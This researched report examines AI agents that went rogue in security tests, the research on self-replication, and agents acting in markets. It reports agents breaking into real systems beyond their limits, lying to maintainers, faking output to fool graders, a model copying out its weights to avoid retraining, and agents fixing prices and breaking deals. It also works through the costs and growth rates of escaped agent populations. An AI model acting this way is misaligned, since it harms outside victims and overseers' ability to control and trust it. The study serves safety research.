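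If honest confusion is the main cause, testers can do a lot to prevent such incidents by telling agents accurately what is real and which systems are off limits. Anthropic thinks that its agents might have behaved differently if they had not been wrongly told that they had no internet access. If agents tend to reason their way past inconvenient evidence, accurate instructions will help less. In either case, the victims face the same attack. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* makes this point, calling the idea that the models meant no harm "cold comfort".

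### Faulty tests, literal-minded agents or a warning

Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train the model to act as people intend. Willison took a similar view of the AISI case. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets with the internet open and the filters off. This explanation fits the Irregular incidents best, because the testers had given the agents false information and then left a connection open.

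It fits the Hugging Face attack much less well, because OpenAI had tried to isolate those agents and they got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The test conditions still mattered a great deal. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure in some cases fell more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but it also means that much of the good behaviour depended on safeguards around the model that its operator can remove.

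Bruce Schneier, a security expert, interprets the incidents differently. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he concluded from AISI's published instructions that the models had found loopholes rather than broken rules, much as a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't intend. He is right in the narrow sense that AISI had not forbidden its agents to contact strangers or invent identities.

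But the models also had rules outside the prompt. As Transformer points out, the document that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character tells it to "basically never" lie to anyone it interacts with, and Mythos 5 lied repeatedly to the maintainers. The Hugging Face agents had explicit instructions to use one particular flaw and no other method. They discussed this rule at length and looked for ways to make it appear that they had followed it, which is worse than reading instructions too literally. At least 96 of the records that METR examined contained command output that an agent had faked, although these were small trials and the agents mostly aimed to fool the automatic grader, not people.

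Schneier's comparison is more useful as a description of the danger than as a defence of the models. Nobody can write instructions that exclude every harmful way of completing a task. People usually don't need such instructions. An employee asked to win a security contest, for example, knows not to deceive a stranger to do it. Judging from their reasoning, these agents often knew this too, but it only occasionally restrained them.

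OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including openly available ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Transformer's article also treats the incidents as a beginning. In it, Paul Christiano, who until recently led AI safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says he expects developers to train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives three of the incidents the same Level 2 rating on the institute's scale for loss of control, including the AISI case, in which no agent had broken out. The shared rating seems reasonable if the scale is meant to measure what agents do to outsiders, but it gives little indication of how hard they are to contain.

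This argument is strongest on ability. Agents found unknown flaws, combined them and divided up the work, and more capable models will presumably do all of this better. The evidence that behaviour is getting worse is much weaker. OpenAI did find that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. However, the newest of Anthropic's three models was the one that stopped when it realised that its target was real, although it had already broken into a company. Three models in three different tests can't establish a trend, as Anthropic acknowledges.

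A more cynical interpretation, that the disclosures were advertising, doesn't cast much doubt on the events themselves. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was "very obviously" public relations first and an admission second. A company may well benefit from a reputation for dangerously capable products, which is a good reason to discount the adjectives in its press releases. But Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR's investigators examined the agents' messages, and GitHub confirmed that AISI's agents had violated its terms of service.

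Nobody yet knows how often agents behave this way, and the published figures are hard to compare. Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, counting only successful intrusions across a large and varied set of tests. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12 runs, but it included failed attempts and used a single difficult exercise with the internet switched on. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, where the filters are on and few customers ask an agent to break into anything. AISI has since searched about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour. In several of these cases, nobody noticed the agent until somebody later read what it had written, so the total number of known incidents will partly depend on how many other organisations search their own records.

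## Staying in operation: computing power, money and copies

OpenAI owned the hardware that the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on, and it paid for their electricity. A rogue agent would have no such backer. It would need hardware or a paid model service to run on, and money to pay for it unless it used stolen machines. It would also need new copies of itself to replace the ones that people shut down.

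### What a rogue agent has to pay for

Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which are expensive to buy but easy to rent by the hour. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for one Nvidia A100 chip, which can run a model with 27 billion parameters (weights), at $1 to $2 an hour. The paper's larger model, with 122 billion parameters, runs on two newer H100 chips, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour together. Running a copy nonstop would therefore cost $24 to $48 a day with the smaller model and $120 to $192 with the larger one.

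An agent can also pay a company to run a commercial model for it. Its own software then needs only a cheap, ordinary server, and the company charges according to how much text the model reads and writes. Alternatively, the agent can hijack someone else's machine and use it for free until the owner notices.

AI agents would have to pay these bills, unlike worms, the self-copying programs that used to spread widely across the internet. A worm uses a small fraction of the machine it infects, while a large model takes up most of an expensive chip. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, notes that an agent would always know precisely how long it had until its resources ran out, and could make them last longer by running its model less accurately. He thinks that lawful online work, such as freelance writing and programming, would probably earn an agent more than enough to keep running.

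Even an agent that pays its bills will lose copies. A cloud company may close its account, or the owner of a hijacked server may wipe the disk. An agent with copies in several places survives the loss of any one of them, and the others can start a replacement. But each copy adds running costs, so copying only helps an agent that can afford the extra computing power or steal it.

### Copying the weights or only the agent's files

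An agent can install its model's weights on another machine, so that the copy can run without any outside service. Or it can copy only the notes, instructions and settings that make it that particular agent, and rent a commercial model to run the copy. Since early 2026, some AI safety researchers have called agents that spread this second way "personality self-replicators".

The files that define an agent are much smaller than a model's weights. In OpenClaw, a popular free program for running agents, these files take up about 50 kilobytes, about as much text as a long magazine article. The weights of the 122-billion-parameter model that Air and colleagues tested take up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. On a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the agent's files would upload in a fraction of a second and the weights in a little over a day.

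An agent that copies only its files can therefore get started much more easily. It has to rent a server, install free software, upload its files and find a way to pay for the model, but it needs no GPU and doesn't have to get past the protections on a commercial model's weights. It can also use the best models on the market, whereas an agent that runs its own weights has to use an open model unless somebody has stolen a better one.

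But renting the model also makes these agents easier to cut off than copies that run on their own weights, which have no shared point where they can all be stopped. Only a few companies sell access to models good enough for long tasks, and any of them can close the accounts that a group of copies relies on. Those accounts may be hard to find, because the copies would look much like any other small web service that sends requests to a model. Once a company has found a pattern that identifies them, though, it could stop thousands of copies in an afternoon.

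An agent could also combine the two methods, renting a commercial model for as long as it can and switching to an open one when a company cuts it off. Switching would currently make it a good deal less capable, since open models trail the best commercial ones, but the fallback improves with every stronger open release.

An agent's files also change more easily than its weights do. The agent edits its notes as it works and its copies inherit the edits, so changes that help copies survive or spread could become more common, much as in natural selection. Exact copies of weights do not vary, and Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that replicates this way can't evolve. For now, the idea that agents could evolve through their notes is mostly speculation.

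### Tests of separate skills

Researchers have been testing parts of this process since at least 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an AI system's ability to make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new systems, and change approach when a plan fails. The definition leaves out escape because the weights might instead leak or be stolen.

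Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time and gave them 12 tasks, all of which they considered easier than replicating in the real world. One of the easiest was to find a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was to trick a particular student, who had agreed to take part, into revealing a university login by email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent researched a different person with the student's name and used what it found to personalise its email. The researchers concluded that the agents were far from able to replicate on their own, but warned that better software or further training could produce much more capable agents from the same models.

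In 2025 a team at AISI built a much larger set of tests. Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, divided self-replication into four domains and wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to cover them:

- **Obtaining weights:** for example, copying a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength.
- **Obtaining resources:** for example, opening an account with a cloud company or passing an identity check.
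- **Replicating onto computing power:** for example, installing a working copy on another machine, which must then be able to do the same.
- **Persistence:** keeping access to those machines for long periods without coming back under human control.

The team tested five leading models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It passed 15 of the 20 families, or nine if only the hardest version of each counts. A model passed if it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because a model with a 7 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would meet it.

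The models were good at tasks with clear rules and interfaces. AISI's *RepliBench*, a summary for general readers, describes them navigating cloud companies' websites, renting machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running. All failed the identity check, often because they tried to draw an ID card from simple shapes, but AISI expected newer image generators to do much better.

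Some of these scores may understate what the models could do. A few models noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, some skipped steps that seemed unethical, and others reported finishing tasks on which they had taken no action.

Later models improved quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had passed 60 percent by the summer of 2025. These models were still better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

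Success on separate tasks does not show that a model can carry out the whole process. Each RepliBench task starts from a clean setup that the testers prepared, whereas a real agent would have to start each step from whatever the previous one left behind, and avoid detection throughout. AISI concludes only that a model that fails the separate tasks probably can't carry out the whole process.

### Tests of the whole chain

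Air and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in early 2026. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of its attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which made up more than half of GPT-5.4's runs.

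The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed a model from Qwen, an open family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The 81 percent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can set up another company's smaller model on a machine it has broken into. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, and the one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33 percent of its attempts on a single chip.

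The results also show that testing only one step can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, which would have earned it full marks on a test of breaking in, but only six of those runs ended with a working copy. The largest Qwen model gained control 30 times and produced nine working copies. Most of its failures after that point occurred when one agent handed the copying over to another.

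The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, a Qwen agent spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. But in separate trials with the largest Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. If each copy had only one attempt, three successes in a row would happen about once in 1,000 tries. A real agent could keep trying until it ran out of money or someone noticed.

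Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects the outcome to look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues largely agree that their experiment was limited. Each server had the right chips, a single easy flaw and none of the usual defences, and the agent knew its address. Few servers on the internet have such chips, so finding vulnerable ones would probably be the hardest part.

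The July attack on Hugging Face weakens this objection a little, because the AI agents broke through a real company's defences. But they installed no copies of themselves there, so no public case yet combines a hardened target with self-replication. The experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI acting without human control. The criminal scenario is easier to bring about, because a criminal can supply the servers, the money and the intention.

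A shortage of chips may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from China, could complete the whole process.

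华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that GLM-5.2 had to spread a small model across eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. In some tests, the agents passed notes about technical problems to their successors, which raised the installation success rate from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent. These tests were again simplified, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps.

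AI copies running on household devices would be very slow. The researchers spread one model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At that speed, a 500-word page takes about half an hour. They estimate that a network of two million hijacked devices, about the size of a real criminal network called Kimwolf, could run some 133,000 such copies but would have only as much computing power as 40 H100 chips. Renting that much computing power would cost less than $4,000 a day at the prices that Air and colleagues give.

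Such a network would be durable because it has no central point that anyone could switch off and pays no rent. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double, and projected that small models would be able to complete the whole chain by the end of 2026. Anthropic had not seen a fully uncontrolled replicator by October, according to *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制* (2026), a report from another Chinese news site, 凤凰网.

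All of these experiments measure what agents can do when told to replicate. There is less evidence that they would do it unprompted. Air and colleagues cite one experiment in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under pressure when they had access to a suitable group of machines. In another experiment they cite, Claude 3 Opus often tried to copy out its own weights after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, and there were none in the incidents of summer 2026.

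Developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once treated the ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards but had stopped doing so by 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases. This is understandable without evidence that models try to replicate unprompted, but a safety policy also has to account for people who would tell a model to replicate.

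### How fast a population could grow

Whether a group of rogue agents grows or dies out depends on a few quantities, which a simple formula can connect:

g = s(r − c)/k − d

Here g is the daily growth rate. Each copy earns r dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run. The agents spend a share s of the remaining money on new copies, which cost k dollars each to start. People shut down a share d of the copies every day.

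Suppose each copy earns $96 a day by doing small jobs online and pays $72 a day for computing power. That is $3 an hour, a little above the rent for one A100 chip and below the rent for two H100s. A new copy costs $500, which covers accounts, deposits and failed attempts. The agents spend all of the remaining $24 a day on copying, so s is 1, and they lose 2 percent of their copies a day. All the numbers are invented except the rough cost of the chips. The growth rate is 24/500 − 0.02 = 0.028, or 2.8 percent a day, so the population doubles in about 25 days.

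Whether the number of copies grows or shrinks depends on how long each one lasts. If people shut down 2 percent of the copies each day, the average copy runs for 50 days and earns $1,200 after running costs, enough to start more than two others. If they shut down 5 percent, the average copy runs for only 20 days and earns $480, which doesn't quite pay for one replacement, so the population slowly shrinks.

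| What changes | Daily growth | Effect on numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% | Double in 25 days |
| People shut down 5% of copies a day | −0.2% | Halve in about a year |
| Agents spend half their spare money on other things | 0.4% | Double in about six months |
| Income falls from $96 to $82 a day | 0% | Stay the same |
| A new copy costs $250 | 7.6% | Double in 9 days |
| Copies run on hijacked machines, and people shut down 7% a day | 12.2% | Double in about 6 days |

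Small changes decide the outcome in most of these cases. A 15 percent drop in income stops all growth, as would a modest rise in the price of computing power. An agent that spends half its spare money on anything other than copying, such as its original goal, barely grows.

Hijacked machines are the exception, because they remove the largest cost. The 7 percent shutdown rate in that row corresponds to owners finding half of the copies within ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, according to a security report that Air and colleagues cite. Even with these shutdowns, the population grows much faster than one on rented machines. The weak point is the income. A copy spread over 15 television boxes writes about 25,000 words a day, which a commercial service could produce for a few cents, so it could hardly earn $96 by selling its work. Hijacked servers with good chips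 could earn that much, but they are scarce.

A population that starts with one copy can also die out by chance. The first copy takes 21 days to save up for a second, and with a 2 percent risk of being shut down each day, it has about a one in three chance of being shut down before then.

Each copy's income would also fall as the copies began to compete for the same work. Suppose that each copy earns r(1 − N/100,000), where N is the number of copies. Growth then stops at about 14,600 copies, when each one earns $82 a day, spends $72 on computing power and puts the remaining $10 towards replacing copies that people shut down. Starting from a single copy that avoided early bad luck, it would take about 11 months to reach half that maximum, or about 7,300 copies.

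The formula's least realistic assumption is that people shut copies down at a steady rate. Agents that rent the same commercial model might lose hardly any copies for months and then lose nearly all of them in a day, when the company that runs the model closes their accounts. Copies that run their own weights on scattered machines would fit the formula better.

### Whether rogue agents could pay for better models

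Rohlf, who doesn't believe in the doomsday scenarios but works through one as a thought experiment, objects that rogue agents would remain limited even if they could support themselves. Lawful work would probably pay for their computing power and for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose, but not for training new models. If he is right, a population of rogue agents might spread but could not make itself much more intelligent.

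The invented population supports his argument. At its full size of 14,600 copies, it saves nothing because all its spare income goes into replacements. It could save the most by stopping at about 7,300 copies, where competition for work is weaker. Each copy would then have $7 a day left after paying for replacements, or about $51,000 a day and $19 million a year for the whole population. By comparison, the leading developers spend billions of dollars a year on computing power.

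The agents also could not avoid this cost by training a new model themselves. Hintze tried this with one of the smallest Qwen models, using its output to train a new model of the same design. After two days on a rented chip, at a cost of $100 to $200, the new model had only about a third of the original's advantage over random guessing on a set of standard tests. Further training helped less and less, and Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. Copying the weights would have reproduced the original exactly for almost no money, but would not have improved it.

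AI agents could earn more through crime. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment (made by victims to recover their locked files) at about $5 million in 2024, so four successful attacks would bring in more than the hypothetical population could save in a year. He accepts that a steady income of this size could in theory pay for training new models. But a $1 billion training programme would take 200 such payments, and a gang that collected that many would attract far more attention from police and security companies than a group of agents doing odd jobs.

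In October 2024, Rohlf also judged autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no existing model could find and exploit flaws in remote systems. Models have since done so in the Palisade experiment and at Hugging Face. His economic argument doesn't depend on that limitation and still holds.

However, rogue agents may not need to train their own models. Developers regularly publish the weights of better open models, and an agent can download them as easily as anyone else. In some of the Palisade runs, agents downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face though nobody had suggested it. A population of agents that could never afford to train a model could still become more capable with each open release. But unless somebody stole a stronger model, it would stay some months behind the leading developers, and the companies trying to shut it down could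 use better models.

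## Earning and trading in markets

The growth calculation in the previous section assumed that each copy of a rogue agent could earn $96 a day, and a modest drop in that income was enough to stop all growth. Agents already run shops and negotiate purchases with their owners' permission, and their results give some idea of whether a rogue agent could earn that much.

Agents enter markets in four main roles. A selling agent decides what to offer and at what price, while a buying agent compares offers and places orders. A trading agent buys shares or currencies, aiming to resell them for more, and a negotiating agent bargains on somebody's behalf. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. The assistant that gives way receives compensation from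 the other, which it can spend on its own user's more urgent requests.

Anthropic tested AI agents as negotiators in Project Deal, an experiment it published in April 2026. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees and closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. Employees with a stronger model got better prices, and those with a weaker one mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. Tomašev and colleagues had warned of such a gap because preliminary studies suggested that the more capable of two assistants tends to get the better deal.

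### Designed or accidental, sealed or open

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. An economy can be built deliberately, for example by researchers for safe experiments, or emerge by accident when many people start using agents at about the same time. The more permeable a sandbox economy is, the more it and the human economy affect each other.

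A simulated market for testing models is designed and almost sealed off from the wider economy. A real shop with an AI manager is also designed, but it is open to that economy, as is automated share trading, which grew up without an overall plan. An unplanned and fully open agent economy is just AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading towards something close to this unless somebody intervenes.

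Completely sealing off an economy of AI agents would make it safe but useless. Suppose agents in a sealed market write software for one another and pay in tokens that nobody can exchange for dollars. People outside can't use the software, and the agents can't spend their earnings on electricity or computing power. For anyone to benefit, goods or money have to cross the boundary, and a crisis can spread through the same connections.

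Agents' markets could be partly sealed off from the rest of the economy if agents traded in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only at supervised points. A crash among the agents would then not immediately drain anyone's bank account, but this protection would weaken as more of the economy's business passed through the agents' markets.

No single actor decides how permeable the economy is. A shop that turns away AI buyers loses orders to a competitor that accepts them, and a bank that refuses to give agents accounts may lose customers to one that does. Each has a reason to open up further, though a crisis would harm everybody. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe permeability as a collective action problem, which people can solve only by coordinating. They are probably right that competition pushes toward openness, but some actors have much more influence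 than others. A few card networks and financial regulators set rules that thousands of shops and banks have to follow.

### Running a real shop

In early 2025 Anthropic had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

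The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For a time it told people to pay into an account that did not exist. Anthropic also reports that one night Claudius invented a conversation with a supplier's employee, then began to claim it was human, and the next morning promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

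Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports much better results from a second phase. Claudius, the agent running the shop, used newer models and better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and a second agent acted as chief executive. By the end, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and Claudius had opened vending machines in New York and London. The most useful change was a rule that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

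These profits depended on customers who weren't trying to cheat. One employee nearly persuaded both agents to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law forbids. Another convinced Claudius that colleagues had elected a man named Mihir to run the business. When Wall Street Journal reporters became the customers, they talked it into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic suspects that the model made these mistakes because it was trained to be helpful, and so behaved more like a kind friend than a shopkeeper. Claudius also needed human approval to spend money.

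Andon Labs had put seven AI-run vending machines in company offices by August 2025 (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the project grew into shops and cafés. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, and gave its AI manager, Luna, $100,000 and a three-year lease. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

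By September, $60,000 was left. Some of the other $40,000 presumably went on opening the shop, but if Luna kept spending at the same rate, the money would run out in the spring of 2027, about two years before the lease ends. The result may understate what Luna could do, because the shop's human lead told Axios that they were "not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). But he and his colleagues also did much of the work, and he later described Luna as little more than an AI with a checklist.

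Many of the failures came from poor memory and a weak grasp of physical surroundings. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked staff to pick it up. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna also forgot a staff policy it had written itself. Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that the shop and the café were still losing money in September, although Andon Labs expected better models to make them profitable.

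### Starting a business alone

A shop has to pay rent and wages, so an online business might suit an agent better. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial with an existing iPhone app. The agent had a computer, an email address, and a bank account and payment card with $350 in total. It was told to grow the business as much as possible. It made several sensible improvements to the app, but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. The agent's cash fell by about $100, and Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447.

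Andon Labs ran a larger test at the end of November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, three of the strongest models on the market, each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, email and web hosting, and could start more agents to help. They could not send unsolicited sales messages. They had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours.

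*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses had lost money by the end. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business. According to the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, Santa Picked Up made four and lost $177, and Exhibit Volume made none and lost $18.

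Few people would have made a profit from a new business in three days either. The businesses also followed rules that a rogue agent might ignore. But a rogue agent would have less time to learn from its mistakes than a company with patient investors. An agent that paid $72 a day for computing power, as in the growth calculation, would use up $1,000 in about two weeks even if it spent nothing on advertising. Both trials suggest that the agents could build a product far more easily than they could find buyers.

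The evidence on trading with real money is also discouraging, though older. In a public contest in late 2025, six leading models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts for just over two weeks. The best gained about 22 percent, but four of the six lost about 30 to 63 percent. The models traded with borrowed money, which magnifies gains and losses, and two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck, so the results are weak evidence of what a trading agent would earn over a year.

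### Simulated business and real collusion

Agents do much better in simulations. Andon Labs began work on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, in late 2024 to find out when AI systems would be able to acquire resources by themselves. Early models could barely carry out a sequence of actions. One acted as if criminals had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

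Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder version that followed. An agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, with daily fees, unreliable deliveries and suppliers who try to take advantage of it. Its score is the average over five runs. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, as Futurism reported. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. That is a profit of about $29 a day, which is good for one vending machine but less than a third of the $96 the growth calculation assumed.

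Profits were lower when models competed. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. They know that the others are AI systems but not which models. In a round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with about $3,200. Opus 5's total was over a third lower than its average without competitors, although the two tests differ in other ways.

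The agents tried to avoid this competition by fixing prices. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, which Anthropic had described days earlier as the least deceptive of its recent models, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3.

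Other models behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In one case it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier models, and testers found none of their other deceptive tactics, but it also earned less. Dishonesty may be profitable in these simulations because they score only the final bank balance. It would probably be less profitable in a real market, where customers can leave and authorities can prosecute.

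### How agents pay and get paid

An agent has no passport or tax number, so a bank won't open an account in its name. The simplest solution is for a person or company to open the account and give the agent the login, as Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs did. The agent can then use an ordinary debit card, and shops may not know that a program is spending the money. The account holder can set a spending limit, see each payment and cancel the card.

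Technology companies are also building payment systems for AI agents. In September 2025, Google announced one in which a user signs a digital permission stating what the agent may buy. The shop can check the permission, and all sides have a record if they later disagree. That same month, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced a way to buy from shops inside ChatGPT. Visa and Mastercard have developed their own systems. All of these tie a purchase to a customer who has already been identified.

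Anyone who can generate a pair of cryptographic keys can send and receive cryptocurrency. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that agents need cryptocurrency to act without a human sponsor and to make very small payments. Card processors typically charge at least $0.30 per transaction, so if one agent pays another $0.001 to answer a question, the fee is at least 300 times the price. In 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched a system in which a website responds to an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays in digital dollars and repeats the request.

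Xu's paper proposes a design and includes no data on its use. Its case for small payments is convincing, but its case for full independence is less so, because most of what an agent needs still comes from companies that can require customers to identify themselves. For example, an agent might receive $1,000 in cryptocurrency without showing identification, but a cloud company could still refuse to rent it a server.

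There is no reliable public measure of how much agents spend. A shop can't always tell whether a person or a program used a card. Cryptocurrency records are public, but a count of transfers doesn't show who decided to make them, and one owner can inflate the count by sending the same dollar back and forth between two wallets.

### When trading programs react to one another

If agents come to make many of these payments, a mistake could spread faster than people can respond. The usual example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The programs involved followed fairly simple rules and were nothing like today's AI agents. The two US market regulators reconstructed the events in a joint report that September:

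1. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with markets already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The selling program aimed to make up 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They soon held more than they wanted and began to sell, often to one another.
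3. This rapid reselling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. From 2:41 the E-mini fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
4. The fall spread to individual shares as traders sold them to match the cheaper contracts. Many automated traders then stopped trading altogether. With hardly any normal offers left, some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000.
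5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by 3:00 most prices were close to where they had been. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The exchange that runs the E-mini market disputed the emphasis on the mutual fund. The fund's order was only about 1 percent of that day's E-mini volume, and the fund sold more than half of it after prices had begun to recover. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2017 study that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it. In 2015 the US government also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' London house, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, to make it look as if more people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may have weakened the market, but many researchers doubt that he caused the crash because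 he had switched off his main program a few minutes before the steepest fall.

Tomašev and colleagues write that trading algorithms are thought to have triggered the crash. The evidence that programs amplified it is much stronger than the evidence about what triggered it. The amplification matters more for a permeable agent economy, because each program can follow a sensible rule while the group produces a result nobody wanted. The crash did little lasting damage to the wider economy, partly because a five-second pause stopped the amplification. US regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, an example of reducing permeability by design.

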